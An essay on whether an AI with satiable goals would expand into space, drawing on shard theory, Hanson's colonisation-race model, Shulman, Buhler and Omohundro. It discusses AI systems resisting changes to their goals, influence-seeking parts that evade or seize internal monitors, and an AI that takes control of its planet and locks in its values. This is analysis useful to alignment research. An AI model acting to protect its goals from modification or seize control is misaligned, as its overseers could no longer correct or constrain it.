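A mind with conflicting drives may eventually examine itself and decide which goals its successor, or its own rewritten self, will have. Alexander Turner and Nate Soares disagreed about which drives would survive this process in an exchange about shard theory. The theory treats values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, someone might want pretzels only when there is a bag of them nearby.

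Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, told a story about developers who train an AI by rewarding it for approaching diamonds. It ends up with a strong shard for diamonds and others for power, reward, games and human approval. The shard for power is the most relevant to Young's argument that wanting something only as a means can't make an AI open-ended, because the AI should stop wanting it once it has achieved its goal. In Turner's story, seeking power helps with so many training tasks that training strengthens the habit, until the AI seeks power even when no other goal requires it.

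Once Turner's AI understands how it works, it has its own alignment problem. Further training could strengthen the power shard at the expense of the others, or some shards could rewrite the mind in their own favour, which Turner calls an "internal coup". He expects the AI to limit how strongly each shard can activate and to install tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values change too much. The AI then resolves conflicts between its shards. For example, it might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss its only chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Both shards would do better if it got the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. By resolving such conflicts, the AI merges its shards into a single fixed utility function.

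In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objected that the result depends heavily on how the mind resolves its conflicts. Someone might loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the enjoyment might not survive reflection. Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would reject any new utility function that led to fewer diamonds. He agreed that strength isn't enough, because the shard must also be active in many situations, including during reflection. He also said the question needed more serious work, such as "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

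A commenter in the same thread suggested that the final goals would come mostly from the one or few shards most closely tied to reflection. Shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because planning already relies on them. Such a mind might treat an urge to eat ice cream whenever it sees some as a quirk to plan around.

If this is right, a satisfied drive has little influence over the design of a successor. The drive to keep the power station running is least active when the station is running well, which is also when the AI has time to design a successor. Turner's reply suggests some protection, because a plan for a successor that neglected the station would threaten the drive's goal, and the drive would become active again and count against the plan. But it would not count against a successor that kept the station running and also took the stars. Turner expected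 shards to trade, and suggested that one kind of comet might go to making diamonds and another to making staples. Such an agreement would satisfy every shard, but the AI would still expand to the comets.

### Minds that would leave the surplus alone

Suppose a mind is only as satisfied as its least satisfied drive, instead of adding its drives up. Its utility is then the smallest of min(x₁, 1), …, min(x₉, 1) and x₁₀. This reaches its maximum of 1 once every drive has one unit, so ten units satisfy the AI completely and it has no use for the other 999,990.

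This depends on how we measure the tenth drive's satisfaction. If we use x₁₀/(x₁₀ + 1), its satisfaction approaches 1 but never reaches it. The tenth drive is then the least satisfied part however much it has, and the AI gives it everything the others don't need. A mind that attends only to its least satisfied part does not expand into space only if a finite amount of resources can raise its insatiable drive to the highest level the others can reach.

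Some drives might also count against expansion itself. An AI could dislike disturbing other star systems, much as Thorstad's concern for other people keeps him from robbing a bank. If the AI adds its drives together, this dislike will reliably prevent expansion only if it grows with the territory taken. Suppose each unit of territory adds one billionth to the total. If expanding at all subtracts a fixed 1, expansion is still worthwhile whenever the AI can gain more than a billion units. If each unit taken instead subtracts two billionths, expansion is never worthwhile. An AI would also not expand if it treated leaving other star systems undisturbed as a strict rule and refused to weigh it against other drives.

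Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. This is a good reason to doubt that a mild objection would be enough to stop expansion. It gives less reason to doubt a strict rule, because the people clearing the forest are mostly not the ones who object, whereas a single mind could apply the rule to everything it does.

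Bargaining between the drives doesn't by itself change this outcome. Under the mathematician John Nash's standard solution, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If every drive gets nothing without an agreement, the result is again one unit for each of the nine and 999,991 for the tenth. Giving each drive a veto over anything that makes it worse off doesn't change this, because the satisfied drives lose nothing when the tenth takes the surplus.

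A stricter veto would work, one that let the mind leave its current plan only if every drive ended up better off. A fully satisfied drive can't be better off, so it would never agree to expand. The tenth drive couldn't get the rule repealed either, since repeal would need the same unanimous agreement. The outcome depends on whether each drive must gain or merely not lose, the same difference between > and ≥ that Armstrong found in satisficers. The tenth drive could still win agreement from any drive that was less than completely secure, for example by offering spare parts from another star system that made the power station slightly safer, but it would have nothing to offer a drive that had stopped caring about small improvements in its chances.

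Christiano's discussion of suppression raises a problem for any such rule. He compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems, and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seekers do. Once the influence-seekers can outthink it, they can avoid detection or take it over. In a mind where nine of ten drives are satisfied, the tenth may be the only one with a reason to keep learning. That isn't inevitable. The AI could assign computing power to enforcing the rule whether or not any drive wanted more, but it would have to do so before the tenth drive gained an advantage.

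### When resources don't buy influence

The competitive argument requires parts with more resources to have more influence over what the whole mind does. In the sum, a drive's resources don't affect its weight, so the tenth drive can receive 99.999% of the resources and still have a weight of ε in the next decision. Selection also has less effect once training ends. In Turner's story, the power shard gains strength because continued training rewards power-seeking decisions. If the AI stopped training itself after taking control of its planet, and nothing else changed its weights, the shard would stop gaining strength.

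Blume and Easley's results about accurate beliefs assume complete markets, in which investors can trade on every possible eventuality. When markets are incomplete, investors with correct beliefs can lose to irrational optimists, because the optimists bid up the price of some assets so far that the others sensibly consume more now and save less. A mind whose parts cannot trade for influence at all is even less like a complete market.

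But fixed votes don't guarantee fixed influence. Christiano describes leaders who lose control of automated institutions they are nominally in charge of, such as military commanders whose orders are ignored. Similarly, a part of an AI that controls what the other parts know, or maintains the hardware they run on, could decide a great deal without gaining votes. An influence-seeking part would have many such opportunities in an AI that runs as thousands of agents with their own budgets, but few in a single program with a fixed utility function. However, a fixed utility function also preserves every drive it starts with, so even a drive with a weight of one in a billion will still be there when all the others are satisfied.

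## The view that settling space selects for whoever expands fastest

An AI has less control over settlers light-years away than over its own parts. On this view, the first settlers' goals hardly matter. Once enough of them are spreading independently, the fastest take the unclaimed stars, and after many generations only the fastest remain at the leading edge of the expansion.

Hanson (1998) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, trying to predict how settlers would eventually behave without knowing their initial motives. Astronomers had mostly relied on intuition about what aliens would want. Some thought life naturally fills every available niche, while others expected advanced civilisations to outgrow the urge to expand.

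### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as almost empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars, which have enough matter and energy to build with. A colony begins when a seed lands at an oasis. In a later and less mathematical account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson imagines seeds from the size of a pollen grain to that of a battleship. The colony grows, builds its own seeds and launches them at oases further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

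Settlers can differ in how long they stay at an oasis, how far they send their seeds, and how fast and sturdy those seeds are. To compare their strategies, Hanson calculates how many of a colony's seeds survive to reach the next region:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A).

Here x is the distance each seed flies and v is its speed, so the flight takes x/v. T is the time from one landing to the next, which leaves T − x/v for the colony to settle in and grow before it launches anything. R(T − x/v) is the resources it has by then, excluding those used for its launch site. C is the resources needed for each additional seed, so R/C is the number of seeds it can launch. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive the flight. Both C and A depend on the seed's speed and hardness (how well it withstands dust and radiation), and A also rises with distance.

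The settlers advance a distance x every T years, so their speed is x/T. At a stable leading edge, they have chosen the distance, timing, speed and hardness that maximize x/T while keeping G ≥ 1. If G were below 1, each generation would be smaller than the last and the line would die out.

An invented example shows why a slower edge can't last. Suppose each flight covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one seed in 1,000 survives. Patient settlers let each colony grow for 80 years, until it can build 2,000 seeds. Two survive, so G is 2, T is 100 years, and the settlers advance at 10% of the speed of light. Hurried settlers launch after 72 years, when a colony can build only 1,100 seeds, so G is 1.1 but T is 92 years. After 9,200 years, the hurried settlers are 1,000 light-years from home and the patient ones are 920 light-years away, a distance the hurried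 settlers reached more than 700 years earlier.

The patient settlers have more surviving offspring per colony, but that doesn't help them at the edge if others already occupy the oases. A third group could overtake the hurried settlers by launching slightly sooner, with a G of 1.05. This can continue until G falls to 1, when any further gain in speed would leave too few survivors to keep the line going.

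At that point R/C equals A, so on average one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony, whether a colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. Hanson compares this with plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows and reproduces.

With losses on this scale, it is worth using far more resources per seed to make each one sturdier. Suppose the danger per light-year is constant and a plain seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving its flight. A seed that is twice as penetrating faces half the danger per light-year, so its chance of surviving the whole flight equals a plain seed's chance of surviving half of it. That chance is the square root of one in a trillion, or one in a million. Doubling the seed's penetration again raises the chance to one in a thousand. On average, then, as many seeds survive from a trillion plain ones as from a million that are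 twice as penetrating or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

A colony at the edge would spend up to a million times as many resources per seed to get the first of these improvements. This also means that a small number of launches isn't necessarily a small danger. If an expansionary variant can build very hard seeds, a thousand of them may be as likely to start a wave as a trillion seeds that each take few resources to build.

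### Which assumptions a satisfied AI would meet

Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies have enough autonomy to act on those values, that waves of settlement start far enough apart for selection to shape the leading edge before they meet, and that the process has gone on long enough. In the 2008 chapter he also assumes that personalities are stable enough across generations for a colony's descendants to resemble it, and that technology has stopped improving much and is available to nearly everyone.

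A satisfied AI would probably have enough time and space, since astronomers see no rival nearby. If it founded colonies, distance would also give them considerable autonomy. A colony 50 light-years away would wait a century for the answer to a question sent home. Hanson argues that settlers on a fast-moving frontier could act largely independently of those far behind them, partly because they could dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably.

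The assumption about values is harder to meet, because an AI could perhaps keep every colony's goal identical by copying it with error correction. But the model may require very little variation. Hanson suggests that one or two settlers determined to win the race above all else could be enough, given enough generations of competition.

Hanson also describes an arrangement that would prevent the race. In it, a strong and stable central government gives all settlers nearly the same personality, and each settler works to stop wider variation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If they all wanted to settle space slowly, they would do so. He thinks such a government could also overrun deviants who launched early by sending richer and more advanced forces after them, as long as the economy at home was growing or innovating quickly. This would become harder once growth at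 home slowed.

A satisfied AI might stop growing as soon as it had its one power station, and it would then lack the growing economy that Hanson relies on to deal with deviants. It could keep a reserve for this purpose, but it would have to decide to do so while it still had everything it wanted.

A more basic limitation is that G counts only the descendants of seeds that have already landed. If the AI never launches any seeds, there are no settlers to compare. Hanson does consider when the first settlers should leave, and concludes that if the danger per light-year is constant, they should wait until growth at home starts to slow. But this assumes that the settlers want their descendants to stay at the leading edge, which a satisfied AI doesn't want. The first launch would need another cause, such as a caretaker with an open-ended goal, a faint drive that never levels off, or a faulty copy.

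The AI might also launch a few seeds for a limited purpose, such as founding backup colonies. Suppose it founds ten, tells them all to stay where they are, and each has an independent 1% chance of disobeying and launching more seeds. The chance that at least one disobeys is about 10%. That colony's descendants could then start a race even though the AI and the other nine colonies were still satisfied.

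Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. That estimate covers humanity's descendants in general, including futures with many competing groups, so it can't be applied to a world that a single satisfied AI controls.

### What remains behind the leading edge

Most settled space would eventually be far behind the leading edge, so the settlers who expand fastest won't necessarily determine what fills the galaxy. Hanson expected settlers who fell behind to keep trying to catch up if they had inherited their ancestors' preferences. They would use whatever supported fast growth and leave soon afterwards. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks standing.

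This may answer the objection that expanding AIs should be visible. In Hanson's model, a wave could have passed through our region long ago and left a large, quiet area with a few untouched stars like the sun. Projects such as enclosing a star to collect its light might take too long for settlers in a hurry. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the sun found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light, which would be surprising if settlers had stayed to use everything.

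But the model also implies a "wall" of new settlement at some distance from us. We should find fewer resources that support rapid growth than ordinary physics predicts, and perhaps old mines, launchers and dead seeds. When Hanson wrote the paper, astronomers had neither found these signs nor ruled them out.

He also allowed for slower waves, which could use resources that the first settlers had rejected. A second wave that started from the same place and travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume, since 0.79^3 is about 0.49. So if a region is quiet, we have to explain why slower settlers haven't filled it since.

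In the 2008 chapter, Hanson gave more attention to settlers who stay behind on purpose. Selection works only weakly against a line that occasionally leaves some resources with colonists who stop racing, so such a line can remain competitive for a long time. If a few colonists stayed at each oasis, or stayed at a few oases and later resettled neighbouring ones, the region would soon be full of well-developed colonies. Hanson assumed that defending these colonies would take far fewer resources than conquering them, so the first colonists to stay could keep their oases indefinitely.

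Colonies in the interior of the galaxy might have goals that have little to do with what made their ancestors expand quickly. Many could want nothing beyond their own star. But they would be there only because expansionary ancestors had brought them, so their restraint would come too late to stop the civilisation from spreading.

### Racing first and using the resources later

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a race to settle space needn't favour settlers who value only expansion. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped at every star to build their ideal society, the Locusts would take nearly everything else. But the Eudaimonians could instead race at almost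 the same speed as the Locusts, claim the most distant galaxies they could reach, and build their ideal society afterwards.

The difference in speed could be tiny. Any self-replicating probe needs an AI to run it, astronomical records for navigation and a vast amount of technical information. Shulman suggested that instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to the data. The probe's other parts would weigh much more than its data storage, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind. Random differences in the distances between stars, or collisions, would affect the race far more.

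The instructions could tell the probe to obey later messages from home instead of describing the ideal society. The Eudaimonians could then keep working out what they wanted while their probes claimed the space for it.

In an endless universe, however, even this difference would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, a lead of one part in a trillion amounts to a trillion light-years, and the faster civilisation would have surrounded the slower one long before then. Shulman answered that we can reach only a finite number of galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so only those within some billions of light-years are accessible, and selection could act only over that limited distance.

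He also thought that settlers would have less reason to waste resources on speed as they approached this limit. At the start, burning one star system for a slight increase in speed might secure many others. Near the end, few would be left to secure, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last ones. The Locusts might burn theirs anyway, but that wouldn't give them any of the systems the Eudaimonians had already claimed.

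In the comments, Hanson accepted much of this, agreeing that a group that controls a large part of the early frontier can keep a large part of the resources that survive the race. To do so, it must compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis is too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

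Another commenter doubted that the probes would keep their original purpose for so long. A variant that dropped the plan for happy societies might expand slightly better, and the others might have to use all their resources for defence. Shulman's answer to the worry about changing purposes again depends on accurate copying. The worry about defence depends on whether a developed star system can defend itself with few resources, as Hanson assumes in his 2008 chapter.

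### Few long jumps and many short ones

Selection has more opportunities when settlers move in short steps. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) contrasts Hanson's model, which has many generations of settlers, with the one in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013). In the 2013 model, a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-replicating probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each of those probes then sends others to the stars around it.

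Settlers moving 10 light-years at a time would need a billion generations to travel 10 billion light-years, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs about two. If each generation had a one in a million chance of producing a lasting change in values, the settlers' values would change about 1,000 times along a single line of descent. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the chance of one such change would be about two in a million.

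The long-range plan still involves a huge number of probes, so even a low error rate could produce many errors. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10^22. If each star had a colony and one in a million colonies had altered values, there would be 10^16 altered colonies. But most would appear when other probes had already claimed the neighbouring stars or were about to reach them. A variant might take over the galaxy it was sent to settle, but it would have little chance of overtaking probes already on their way to other galaxies.

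Physical limits on speed weaken selection further. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy and cuts the travel time by less than 1%. Dust and radiation also become more dangerous at higher speeds. Sandberg concludes that powering an expansion takes very few resources compared with the space it can reach, although competitors at the speed limit might still launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success.

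The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* argues that competition would return even with long jumps. A probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan does nothing for most of its journey. Suppose that ten thousand years after it leaves, someone launches a second probe that travels at the same speed but can gather material and copy itself on the way. When the second probe arrives, the first has had ten thousand years to spread, enough to cover only part of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. The second has become a fleet by then and reaches the rest of the galaxy almost at once.

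These travelling probes could also host societies that did research and competed for the material ahead. A single journey could then span many generations, and settlers might burn much of what they found as fuel. A commenter pointed out that a probe would have to accelerate anything it collected to its own speed or stop to pick it up, both of which take a lot of energy. The reply was that a probe could stop rarely enough to average more than 90% of the speed of light, and that probes would then compete to make the fewest stops.

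So the strength of selection partly depends on engineering that nobody has done. If self-replicating probes can grow in flight, selection might again act over the many generations Hanson describes. Otherwise, the values of whoever sends the first long-range probes could have a lasting effect. Sandberg warns that those who launch the probes would have to agree on any rules before the probes spread out, because they couldn't enforce coordination over such distances afterwards.

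### Selection within and between civilisations

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) extended Hanson's argument from settlers at the leading edge to whole civilisations. Some values lead their holders to expand more than others do, so, other things being equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the civilisations and AIs that control the most resources. Someone who values spreading for its own sake will probably settle more space than someone who hates causing "space pollution". Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is very uncertain about how strong the effect would be.

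Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Within a civilisation, members have different values, and those who expand most control a growing share of its resources. Selection between civilisations happens when whole civilisations differ in their values and the most expansionary ones take more territory. He expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger, unless the values in control first become fixed for a very long time (value lock-in). After lock-in, only selection between civilisations remains.

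A satisfied AI that controls its planet and permanently keeps its values would be a case of early lock-in. Selection within its civilisation would have no variation to act on. Selection between civilisations wouldn't change its values either, but if even a few AIs elsewhere expanded, they would control almost all the settled space. This strengthens Aaronson's complaint about theories in which aliens just lose interest in space.

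A commenter thought both effects would probably be weak. Strong selection seems to need "lots of diverse agents competing over a lengthy period", and the commenter saw only fairly weak selection pressure in the competition to control advanced AI. The people trying to control it seemed more grabby than average, but not drastically so.

Buhler replied that the relevant race had hardly begun. He imagined an AI whose creators could still influence its values. Some want expansion whatever the consequences, while others want it only if it is safe. If the groups race separately, we should expect the first to win. If the cautious group joins the other's project to make it safer, its members slow the project and gradually lose their place in it. Both outcomes require an AI that serves several groups with conflicting aims. They don't apply to an AI that has already taken control and has no interest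 in expansion, unless its parts or copies later come to disagree.

Buhler thinks Shulman's argument is a better reason to expect weak selection than the hope that advanced civilisations will converge on moral truth. Agents with very different goals may all decide to settle space first and pursue those goals later. Another commenter added that, with good enough engines, even slightly expansionary civilisations could travel at close to the speed of light, so extremely expansionary ones would have little advantage.

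In a 2025 follow-up, Buhler applied a related argument to human judgement. People who know how to influence the far future will probably influence it more, but evolution hasn't favoured those whose influence does more good than harm in the very long run. He concluded that we have no good grounds for confidence about which actions would improve the far future. One commenter questioned whether a judgement needs that kind of evolutionary history to be justified. A satisfied AI would face a similar problem if it had to predict what its successors would do over ten thousand years, because its makers could not have trained it on results that far ahead.

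### Values that give no reason to race

According to Shulman's argument, selection for fast expansion doesn't eliminate ambitious values as long as their holders are patient. The Eudaimonians join the race because every additional star system will eventually let them create more happy lives. But the AI with the power station gains nothing by claiming another galaxy, no matter how long it waits before using that galaxy.

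Hanson notes that a personality might be happy to lose the race if it thought winning required too great a sacrifice. A satisfied AI could lose without giving up anything it wanted. Selection may do little to favor Locusts over people who want galaxies full of happy societies, since both have reason to travel at nearly the maximum speed. But it would favor both over an AI that never leaves home.

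The AI would have a reason to race if it needed distant territory to protect its power station. This is less likely if, as Hanson assumes, defence takes far fewer resources than conquest. Sandberg makes a similar assumption, because defenders could destroy their resources before invaders captured them, so the invaders would lose more than they gained. But he points out that this wouldn't deter an invader that wanted something other than resources, and Hanson allows that destroying an oasis from far away might take few enough resources to be practical. If so, the AI might settle nearby stars as a buffer. This expansion would have a limited purpose, but the new colonies would create more chances for variants to appear.

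Leaving nearby stars unclaimed is also risky, because a weaker rival could use their resources to get ahead. Sandberg gives an example in which two groups start from the same solar system and race to a destination 200 light-years away. The stronger group has 80% of the resources and travels there directly at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. The weaker group would take 361 years if it also went directly, but it can get there in 214 years by gathering resources from nearby space first. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering them. Sandberg says the stronger group made a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby resources itself. A satisfied AI would leave such resources unclaimed because it had no use for them, and a variant that escaped with a small share of its equipment could use them to grow.

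## The view that an AI in control can keep its successors' values fixed

Selection among settlers can't begin until some of them want different things, and on this view an AI that controls its planet can prevent that. It has a reason to keep its goals, no rival can force it to change them, and it can copy its values far more exactly than an animal copies its genes. If every successor and copy is as satisfied as the original, none has a reason of its own to leave.

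### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently capable AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books. By the agent's current goals, becoming a book burner is worse than giving up on books, because its future self would work against what it now wants.

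An agent can also foresee that its later versions will want to redesign themselves. Omohundro therefore expects it to work out exactly what its goals are and state them explicitly, so that the redesigns still serve those goals.

He allows three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal about its own utility function, such as wanting its stored utility function to have the value zero. If its utility function took up a lot of storage, it might delete parts it didn't expect to use. Or it might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harmed it, and reveal this to its enemies as a deterrent. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases of outside pressure. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that kept some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. None of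 this seems likely to affect the AI with the power station, which has no creditors or enemies and whose goal takes very little storage.

However, a satisfied AI has less reason to resist some changes than Omohundro's chess-playing robot does. The robot would refuse to be given a desire to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Suppose someone offers to change the AI's utility from min(x, k) to min(x, k) + εx, which adds a slight desire for each additional star. The changed AI would still run the power station, so the original goal gives it a reason to refuse only if expansion might endanger the station.

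A rule against all changes to the goal would avoid this problem. Checking that a successor's goal is identical to the original's is easier than working out which differences are harmless, and a satisfied AI would lose little by being strict. But the argument for goal preservation doesn't show that a satisfied AI would adopt such a rule.

### Ending competition

Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 warning that unrestrained evolution could gradually eliminate every kind of being we care about while still producing complex and intelligent organisations. Bostrom proposed global coordination as the remedy, and in 2006 he discussed the singleton, an authority that could provide it. A singleton can prevent selection by controlling how much computing power each copy receives, even if some copies come to want more.

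In *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler expects competition to end with the first superintelligence. It will stop others with different goals from establishing themselves, because any rival could threaten what it wants. He imagines the result as a single enormous organism that never dies or reproduces, and so decides for itself how it will change. He points to regulators who limit monopolies as a reason companies haven't already merged in this way, but he doubts that regulators could restrain a superintelligence. He allows that if academics or an open-source project released the technology, many superintelligences might appear at once and compete for a long time. An AI that already controls its planet is past that stage, but it might not bother to stop a variant that didn't disturb its station.

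*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how such control could last. It draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve some values indefinitely. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives it the power to do so, and stores copies in several places. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, the original can be run again to check whether they still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this with summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

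People have never been able to control the future like this, because they die and can't choose exactly what their children will value. Digital minds don't age, and their makers could choose their preferences. New inventions have also overturned many regimes, but MacAskill expects this to stop once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can.

He adds that control doesn't have to be permanent at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. To illustrate with invented numbers, if control lasts for ten years at a time and has a 1% chance of failing in each period, it has a 50% chance of surviving for about 690 years. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, with the same 1% risk, control has a 76% chance of surviving twenty-seven periods, which cover more than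 a billion years. But this requires the AI to keep getting better at staying in control. A satisfied AI that stopped improving as soon as it had its power station would be closer to the first case, where control lasts only ten years at a time.

### Copying values without errors

In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, says he thinks a society could remain stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital. Those who wanted stability could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo any change.

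A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how powerful this method is. If a billion bits describe the AI and its values, and each bit has a one in a billion chance of changing during copying, a plain copy contains one error on average.

Suppose the AI makes three copies and combines them by majority vote, giving each bit the value that at least two copies agree on. A bit comes out wrong only if two copies have an error in the same place. The chance of this is about 3 × (10^-9)^2 for each bit, or 3 in a billion for the whole file. With five copies, three must have an error in the same place, and the chance of this is about 10 × (10^-9)^3 for each bit.

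| Method | Average errors per finished copy | Faulty copies expected in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 1 | about 63 billion |
| Majority vote of three | 3 in a billion | about 300 |
| Majority vote of five | 1 in 10^17 | about one in a million chance of even one |

Five copies of a billion bits take up 625 megabytes, so this protection uses hardly any resources. If the AI repeats the vote every time it copies itself, errors are also unlikely to build up over the generations.

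Most random errors would break the AI or do nothing noticeable, and very few would leave it working well but wanting more. For example, the AI might store its target k, the one-gigawatt output of its power station, as a 64-bit whole number of watts. One billion fits into 30 bits, which leaves 34 zeros in front. Changing any of those zeros to a one would at least double the target, and changing the first would make the AI want about nine billion more power stations. But a random error has only about a one in 29 million chance of hitting one of those zeros. Among 100 billion plain copies, about 3,400 would have a larger target. With a majority vote of three, the chance that even one copy would have a larger target is about one in 100,000.

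A neural network has no single number like this, so it is harder to estimate how often an error would produce a working agent with expansionary values. The calculation also assumes that errors in different copies are independent. Suppose one error in a million affects every copy in the same place, perhaps because the same faulty chip wrote them all. Voting can't detect these errors, so about 100,000 copies in 100 billion would be faulty, no matter how many copies voted.

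The AI could catch nearly all copying errors with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file before copying begins. A randomly altered file has only about one chance in 10^77 of matching a 256-bit checksum. Sabotage is harder to prevent, because a copy of the AI with enough authority could rewrite both the file and the checksum.

### Copies that keep starting again

A perfect copy can still change once it starts working. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a way to prevent this in whole brain emulations, which are software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman imagines saving an emulation at a particular moment, running copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspecting their software. If their motives prove trustworthy, more copies of the same version do the actual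 work. Each agrees to let a fresh copy replace it after a short time, before experience can change its values.

Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies of one trusted emulation, perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents. In a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

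Suppose a copy's values take one random step each day, so their typical distance from the original grows with the square root of the number of days. After ten thousand years of continuous work, the copy's values would typically be about 1,900 steps from the original. If a fresh copy replaced it every week, the typical distance would never exceed about 2.6 steps.

Starting again also erases what the copy has learned. Shulman suggests that for longer jobs, the group could save a new version after it has learned what the job requires, and copy that version. But learning may have changed the new version's values, so the group has to repeat the tests, and the speed of testing limits how fast it can safely learn.

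Identical values don't guarantee shared aims. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman, pointed out that if every emulation believes the individual comes first, sharing that belief won't make them a superorganism. A similar problem could make a satisfied AI expand even if its values never drift. If its goal is to have a power station of its own, a million perfect copies will want a million power stations, but if its goal is to keep one particular station running, that station can satisfy them all.

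Shulman's account suggests why an AI might avoid this mistake when it makes copies. Suppose emulation A creates B and C and cares equally about both. A's wishes are more likely to come true if B and C also care equally about each other, so A has a reason to make them that way. The AI would likewise have a reason to tell its copies to look after its own station instead of each seeking another station.

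Hanson thought that keeping one standard version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may end up with skills that nobody can combine in a single mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also observed that evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably have some drawback, such as less mental agility.

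These disadvantages are serious in a competitive market, where a slightly more productive group could leave the others unable to pay for their hardware. They matter less to a satisfied AI with no competitors. It can accept slow progress if it already knows enough to protect its power station, and it can design its workers instead of adapting human minds.

### When the AI keeps learning

Majority votes and checksums protect stored data, but an AI that learns can change its values without any copying error. How likely this is depends partly on how its mind is organised. If its goal is in a separate file that the rest of the mind reads but never alters, protecting that file may be nearly enough to keep its values fixed. Hanson doubts that large minds can generally separate their values from everything else. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and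 finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

Even with a separate file, the AI has to interpret the file's contents. Suppose the file contains an instruction to keep the power station secure. The AI first takes this to mean posting guards and storing spare parts. A million years later, a better-informed successor discovers that a nearby star may explode and damage the station, and concludes that it must dismantle the star to keep the station secure. It then looks for threats from stars further away, and so begins to expand even though the file has not changed.

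Running the original AI again to check this reasoning would offer some protection, because the original hasn't spent a million years getting used to the successor's ideas. But it might not understand the astronomy and have to rely on the successor to explain it. Asking more copies of the original wouldn't help much. A thousand judges who each had an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument would almost never all accept it, but identical copies that hear the same explanation are likely to make the same mistake, so the chance that they all accept it stays close to 10%. The AI could reduce this risk by giving the copies different evidence or by having some of them look for objections.

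The AI could also forbid its successors from reconsidering what the goal means. This would rule out a gradual shift from guarding the station to dismantling stars, but it would also prevent them from correcting a mistake in the original interpretation.

### Verifying a more capable successor

A more capable successor isn't a copy of its maker, so the maker can't compare files to confirm that they have the same goals. It has to work out what the new design will try to do. It can't predict every decision the successor will make, because an AI that could make all those decisions itself would hardly need the successor.

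Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this task in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. Their agent acts only if it can prove that the action meets its standards. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. To approve the successor without checking each of its future actions, the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

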